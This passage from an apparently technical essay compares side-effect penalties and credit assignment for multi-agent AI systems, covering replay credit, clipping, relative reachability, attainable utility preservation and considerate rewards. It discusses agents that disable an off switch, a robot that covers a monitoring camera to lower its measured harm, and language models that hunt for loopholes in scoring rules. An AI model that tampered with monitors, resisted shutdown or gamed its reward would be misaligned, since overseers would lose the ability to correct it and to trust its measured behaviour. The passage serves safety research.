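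To fit the model to free text, COSAC sorted each agent's messages in the coding task into at most eight groups by similarity. In the model, a message's direct effect then depends only on its group, so a message with a harmful command would have the same direct effect as harmless messages in its group. The method also covers only one decision per agent, and the paper leaves open the case of many steps.

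### Replaying the run

Rerunning the later agents is another way to find out how they would respond. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of language models that communicate in writing, using a method called C3. C3 goes back to a recorded point in a run, replaces one message with an alternative from the same agent, and lets the later agents finish the task. The credit for a message is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives. In the blocked aisle, one replay with the aisle blocked and one with it clear would give the right order 81% of the time, a tie 18% of the time and the wrong order 1% of the time. More replays would settle the order.

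Chen and colleagues prove that this credit is unbiased if the record of the run contains everything that affects what happens next. The method uses no fitted model, so interactions between agents cause no bias. On a team of two, they compared rankings of alternative messages with a reference ranking that used 16 replays per message. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.69 for C3 with four replays and 0.29 for a learned model trained on the same data. The correlation between two such references was 0.73. After training, teams with C3 scored 8.28 percentage points higher on a set of maths problems than teams with shared credit.

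The drawback is the number of replays. With a fixed number of replays at each decision, the noise doesn't grow with the number of agents. But eight replays for a whole run can't cover five decisions, since each needs at least two alternatives. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that the number of replays needed rises with the length of the run and the number of messages. When *COSAC* gave all methods the same number of reward measurements, C3 did worse than shared credit because it used so many on replays that few were left for training. Which method is better depends on how expensive each measurement is, and harm can be expensive to measure if people have to judge it.

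*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses a comparison that takes less computation, which is to remove an agent. In its tests, a "thinker" reasons about a maths problem and a "solver" gives the answer. To find the thinker's credit, the solver answers again without seeing any reasoning, so it responds to the change. The paper proves that this adds no bias to the learning signal as long as the result without the thinker doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote in that run. The solver's credit can't be found this way, because removing the solver leaves no answer.

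Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of its message, and that more runs don't fix this. But by their own proof, the error is the same for every message the agent could have sent at that point, so it doesn't change how those messages rank. The offset in an exactly matched penalty works the same way, and robot 1's gap is 8 whether the baseline is its absence or the average. The error does matter when comparing the credits of different agents, for example to decide who was to blame.

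Under one training algorithm, removal gave 1.0 to 2.2 points higher accuracy than shared credit on the main maths test for all four models. Under another, one of two models did 2.6 points worse with removal. Removal also requires extra checks of the answer, and the comparisons didn't equalise computation.

All three papers tested their methods on team reward, and none trained agents to avoid a harm. A harm may be much rarer than a wrong answer. If it happens in one run out of a hundred, 89% of batches of 12 runs contain no harm, and a model fitted only to such a batch gives every agent a charge of zero. For replays, Chen and colleagues give no guarantee when the outcome depends on an outside world that the record can't restore, which is often where side effects happen. A replay can restore a conversation between agents, but it can't unsend an email or mend the glassware, so the designer needs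 a simulation or an isolated copy of the system that includes the things the agents might damage.

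## Should an agent's penalty follow total harm at all?

An agent can also lower the total harm by stopping others from causing it, and a penalty that tracks the total rewards the agent for doing so. Suppose three robots are about to enter the corridor with threshold harm, where together they will cause a harm of 30. A fourth robot has no delivery to make there, and its default action is to wait. If it parks in front of the other three and blocks them, the harm is 0. Its difference penalty is then 0 − 30 = −30, which is equivalent to 30 points of task reward. The penalty would be the same if it had blocked three people with trolleys instead.

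This is interference, where an agent stops other agents or people from causing changes in order to lower its own penalty. To avoid it, a designer can alter the difference penalty D in two ways. Clipping replaces every negative value with 0, so the fourth robot gains nothing by stopping the others. Taking the absolute value turns −30 into +30, so the robot is penalized for changing the harm in either direction. In the table, the robot can also hold open a side door, which gives people another way through, or leave its load in a side passage, which makes things worse.

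| Fourth robot's action | Total harm | Difference penalty | Clipped | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its load in the side passage | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Waits (default) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the side door open | 20 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Parks in front of the three | 0 | −30 | 0 | 30 |

The three penalties agree when the robot adds harm. If two actions both do at least as much harm as the default, their clipped penalties differ by exactly the difference in harm. When actions do less harm than the default, the clipped penalty stays at 0 while the harm changes, so it isn't factored. The absolute penalty changes by the right amount for these actions but in the wrong direction, so the one that prevents the most harm gets the largest penalty. Of the six pairs of actions in the table, the difference penalty ranks all of them correctly, the clipped penalty three and the absolute penalty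 one.

In all three versions, the penalty is D when D is positive and c × D when D is negative, where c is 1 for the difference penalty, 0 for clipping and −1 for the absolute value. Any c above 0 gives a factored penalty, because the penalty still rises with the harm when the others' behaviour is held fixed. With c = 0.1, the robot gets a penalty of −3 for parking in front of the three, so it will stop them only if it loses less than 3 in task reward by doing so.

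Suppose a robot chooses only between the corridor and the detour, and the detour never does more harm than the corridor. Clipping then changes nothing if the detour is the default, but it removes the penalty altogether if the corridor is. The choice of default therefore affects the robot's incentives under the clipped penalty, whereas it affects only learning under the unclipped difference penalty.

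Clipping can also stop agents from cooperating, even when nobody would call the cooperation interference. In the tank with two valves, the harm is 10 when exactly one valve is open. Suppose the outlet is open 80% of the time. The average harm is then 8 if the inlet agent keeps its valve closed and 2 if it opens the valve. With "closed" as the default, the difference penalty for opening correctly averages −6. The clipped penalty counts the 80% of cases in which opening helps as 0 and averages +2, so the agent keeps its valve closed. Clipping the average instead of each outcome would give 0 for both actions, so the agent's task would determine its choice.

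### Why a factored penalty rewards interference

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an interference incentive. A side-effect signal creates one if an agent that receives only that signal, with no task reward, could do better than by following its default behaviour.

By this definition, a penalty can't be both factored and free from interference whenever the agent can prevent harm. When some action a leads to less harm than the default d, given what the others are doing, a factored penalty must be lower for a than for d, so an agent without a task prefers a. The clipped and absolute penalties create no such incentive, because both are 0 at the default and never negative. This argument applies Krakovna and colleagues' definition to the per-agent penalties and isn't in their paper.

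The definition is broad, since it treats holding a door open and parking in front of people alike. It also assumes that the default course of events is acceptable, or at least not the agent's responsibility. Krakovna and colleagues say that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but that these aren't the agent's side effects because the agent doesn't cause them.

### Counting only losses

Krakovna and colleagues developed this view for single agents whose designers have no list of harms, and therefore no H. Their earlier proposal, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measures side effects by the situations the agent can no longer bring about. The reachability of a state s from the current state is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with the number of steps it needs, and is 0 if it can't get there. The penalty is

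average over all states s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 ),

where R is reachability and the baseline is a state for comparison. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so breaking two vases costs more than breaking one.

The maximum with 0 is the same clipping as before, but applied to each state separately, so preventing harm in one place doesn't cancel out harm caused in another. If a robot prevents 30 units of harm in the corridor and causes 5 elsewhere, clipping the total gives 0, while clipping each place separately gives 5.

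Clipping alone doesn't remove interference, because the result also depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent has to reach a goal square and can take the dish off the belt on the way. Suppose only the loss of the dish counts, with a value of 1.

| How the penalty works | Leaves the dish on the belt | Takes it off |
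|---|---|---|
| Losses compared with the starting state | 1 | 0 |
| Losses compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Changes in both directions, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Difference from doing nothing, unclipped | 0 | −1 |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalized for what the person eats. The experiments gave the same result. On a scale where 1 is the best performance and 0 means taking the sushi, relative reachability scored 0 with the starting state as the baseline and close to 1 with baselines in which the agent does nothing. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Scores were similar whether the penalty counted only losses or changes in both directions, as expected from the table, since neither version rewards the agent for taking the dish.

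The 2020 paper replaced the penalty with a reward for being able to do possible future tasks. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi once per episode, even though this now meant a longer route. With a baseline, which limited the reward to tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing, it never took the sushi. When a neural network estimated the reward, the rates were 0.64 without the baseline and 0.05 with it. The baseline didn't change how many side effects the agent caused in three other types of gridworld, but only the agent changes those worlds, so the baseline had no outside changes to filter out.

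The two papers disagree about when the "doing nothing" baseline should start. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have broken it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks there, and some penalties lead the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The 2018 paper avoids this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent opens a door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so a step-by-step baseline gives the agent no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend starting the baseline at the beginning of the episode. Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo an effect of the agent's own action, but only closing the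 door is desirable, and a baseline can't distinguish the two without information about which effects people want.

### Counting changes in both directions

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency*. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent estimates the most reward it could collect after taking an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two estimates, divided by the total reward the agent could collect if it did nothing.

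Penalising gains as well as losses discourages an agent from gaining power. Suppose people will switch an agent off if it does nothing. If it disables its off switch, it can collect more reward of every kind, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero. A penalty on the absolute change would be large. The same penalty would apply to a robot that gains control over its surroundings by holding other agents back. The absolute version is a wrong measure of harm because it counts gains as harm, but this also makes it useful against agents that gain power.

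Turner and colleagues tested versions of the method in five gridworlds. In one, blocking a pallet that is moving towards a person counts as interference. In another, the agent can rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt. In a third, the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off switch.

| Penalty | Leaves the pallet alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Leaves the off switch alone |
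|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both directions, compared with doing nothing at this step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Losses only, compared with doing nothing at this step | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both directions, compared with never having acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both directions, compared with the starting state | No | Yes | No |

An agent with no penalty also leaves the pallet alone, so this test shows only whether a penalty creates a new incentive to interfere. A penalty that counts gains also penalises the agent for improvements. In their work on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues found that penalising changes in both directions protected the off switch in the same way, but warned that it can discourage an agent from making desirable changes.

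Later work has kept both versions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, a 2025 paper about agents meant to help others, penalises only actions that make things worse than doing nothing at that step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the absolute value but lets the designer use any scoring function, and adjusts the weight of the penalty during operation to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

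An agent can compute the relative reachability and attainable utility preservation penalties for itself, but both measure what that agent could still do. If a robot blocks a corridor that only people need, its own options and its penalty hardly change. The sushi and pallet experiments also had only one learning agent, so they don't show what happens when many learners have such penalties.

### What the others lose

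The fourth robot's gain of 30 doesn't account for the task reward lost from the three deliveries it stops. If each delivery was worth 12, the designer saves 30 in harm but loses 36 in task reward, ending up 6 worse off. An exactly matched penalty aligns each robot's incentives with the designer's only if each robot's task reward depends on its own action alone. This assumption fails when one robot physically blocks others.

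Stopping only one of the three would also have kept the corridor open, because people can get past two robots. The designer would have gained 30 − 12 = 18. Under a penalty based on harm alone, stopping one robot and stopping all three are equally good. If the designer adds the others' lost task reward to the fourth robot's penalty, the penalty becomes −18 for stopping one and +6 for stopping three, so the robot correctly stops only one. Part of the apparent problem with making the penalty follow the total therefore comes from leaving lost task reward out of that total.

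Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Be Considerate*, build the welfare of others into the agent's reward. In the simplest version, the agent finishes its task and others then act in the world it leaves behind. Its reward is

α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the expected future reward of the others,

where the second part arrives when the agent finishes, with a discount. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much each part counts. For agents that act at the same time, each agent's expected reward goes into the sum at every step. With all the coefficients equal to 1, this is the team reward.

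In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a workshop with a single key. The second agent followed a fixed policy, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues varied how much the first agent cared about the second.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
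| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave little weight to the second, it walked out with the key. By returning the key, it lost 1 point and spared the second agent a loss of 90, so a weight just over 1/90 was enough to make it do so. At weights above 1, it also let the second agent go first, which moved 8 points to the second agent without improving the total.

The considerate reward can still lead to interference. In another example, three agents are heading for an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. If the first agent crosses it, the second agent loses 20. With a weight of 1 on the second agent, the first agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it builds a fence at a loss of 50, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path. The interference comes from the higher weight, which makes saving the second agent 20 count as 200.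 At equal weights, the fence wouldn't be worth building, since it would mean losing at least 50 to save 20.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version that counts only losses, by capping the future value under each possible value function at its level in the starting state. With the uncapped reward, an agent choosing where to leave a doll for others to play with moved it closer to most of them. With the capped reward, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one of the others worse off. They note that an agent with the capped reward might still do harm and then just enough good to make up for it. Since the cap applies to each value function separately, the good would have to raise the same value function that the harm lowered.

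The paper on the considerate reward lists several limitations. An agent may avoid ever finishing so that it is never penalized for what it leaves behind. Different agents' rewards may be on different scales. The method also needs realistic estimates of what the other agents value, and the paper doesn't explain how to get them. In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's test with two mobile robots, their adaptation of the considerate reward led to side effects in 46.8% of states, compared with 40.3% when the robots ignored side effects.

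Leaving people out of the total is a practical risk for assistants that work for one user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that an assistant that increases its user's ability to influence the environment can reduce a bystander's ability to do the same. This happened in 27% to 96% of their randomly generated gridworlds, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and capabilities.

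### When the measure of harm is wrong

In practice, a penalty tracks measured harm. Let M be measured harm and U be unmeasured harm, so that total harm is H = M + U. When an agent switches actions, a penalty factored with respect to M rises or falls with M, whatever happens to U. If the switch lowers M by 2 and raises U by 10, the penalty falls while total harm rises by 8.

Suppose ten robots use the saturating corridor, where they cause a total harm of 24.0 and a monitor counts them. A back passage takes the same time, but each robot there causes a harm of 4 that the monitor doesn't detect. Under an exactly matched penalty, every robot gains at least 0.95 by switching, so all ten switch, and a more learnable penalty only makes them switch sooner. The measured harm is then 0, but the real harm is 40.

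Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that designers can't identify every side effect in advance, because agents end up in many settings. They also point out the opposite problem, that penalizing any deviation from a baseline may punish good side effects. The sushi example has this second problem. If the measure of harm didn't count a meal as a loss, an unclipped difference penalty would give the agent no reason to take the dish.

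Making a penalty heavier doesn't extend it to harms that the measure leaves out, because multiplying a penalty of 0 still gives 0. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies models that search for loopholes in scoring rules, such as a rule that deducts 100 points for a suspended account. The paper multiplied the negative items by factors from 0 to 20 and also tried several methods that restrain the model during training. These narrowed or slowed the search for loopholes but didn't fundamentally change what the model was optimising.

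The choice of measure can also hide harm. In the experiments in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, a penalty nearly halved the share of "trap" favours that harmed an absent team's work, but that team's success rate stayed at 98–99% throughout. A designer who measured harm by the team's success rate would have seen almost nothing to penalise.

An agent may also be able to change the measurement. If the fourth robot covers the camera that watches the corridor, the measured harm falls from 30 to 0 while people remain stuck. The difference penalty is then −30, the same as if the robot had really stopped the other three. The clipped penalty is 0 and the absolute penalty is +30. Neither of these prevents all tampering, because a robot that caused the harm itself could cover the camera and cut its own penalty from 30 to 0. But a clipped penalty is never negative, so tampering can at most remove the agent's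 own penalty.

### Serving the total or answering for one's own part

The case for making an agent's penalty follow total harm is that some harm is easy to prevent, and the agent best placed to prevent it may not be the one causing it. Some agents exist only to prevent harm by others. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe "environment shaping", in which a helper makes small changes to the surroundings so that another agent does less damage. The helper might be a person who rolls up the rug before the robot arrives with its box, or it might be another machine. With a clipped penalty and inaction as the default, a mechanical helper would get a penalty of 0 however much harm it prevented. Saisubramanian and colleagues also require that the changes leave the other agent able to complete its task, a condition that the fourth robot's blockade doesn't meet.

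The opposing view is that each agent should answer only for the harm it adds. If the three robots heading for the corridor have difference penalties, each already faces the full penalty of 30, and one will turn back if the detour reduces its reward by less than that. The fourth robot then needs no incentive to stop them. That incentive matters mainly when the others have no working penalty, as with people or another company's robots, and the designer usually has the least right to stop these. A jam of the designer's own robots is the important exception. No robot in the jam could clear the corridor alone, but an outside agent that redirected eight of the ten would prevent all the harm.

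Anyone who takes the second view still has to decide how much harm an agent adds. *HARP* (2026), which measures harm in teams of language-model agents under attack, keeps one score for the compromised agents and another for every agent that took part. If a compromised agent does 2 units of damage and leads its teammates to do 6 more, the scores are 2 and 8. Clipping doesn't settle which score should set the compromised agent's penalty, because that depends on whether the counterfactual lets the teammates respond.

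*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives each agent a penalty proportional to its responsibility score, and derives the smallest penalty that keeps emergent harm within a chosen bound. The paper compares its penalties to potential-based shaping. But such shaping doesn't change the Nash equilibria, while these penalties are supposed to make the bad ones unstable, so the comparison doesn't support the bound.

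A designer could combine the two views by giving full credit for preventing harm from the designer's own agents and none for stopping people. The penalty would then have to depend on whom the agent stopped as well as on the total harm. If two robots and a person with a trolley are about to block the corridor together, stopping any one of the three lowers the harm by 30, but only stopping a robot would earn credit.
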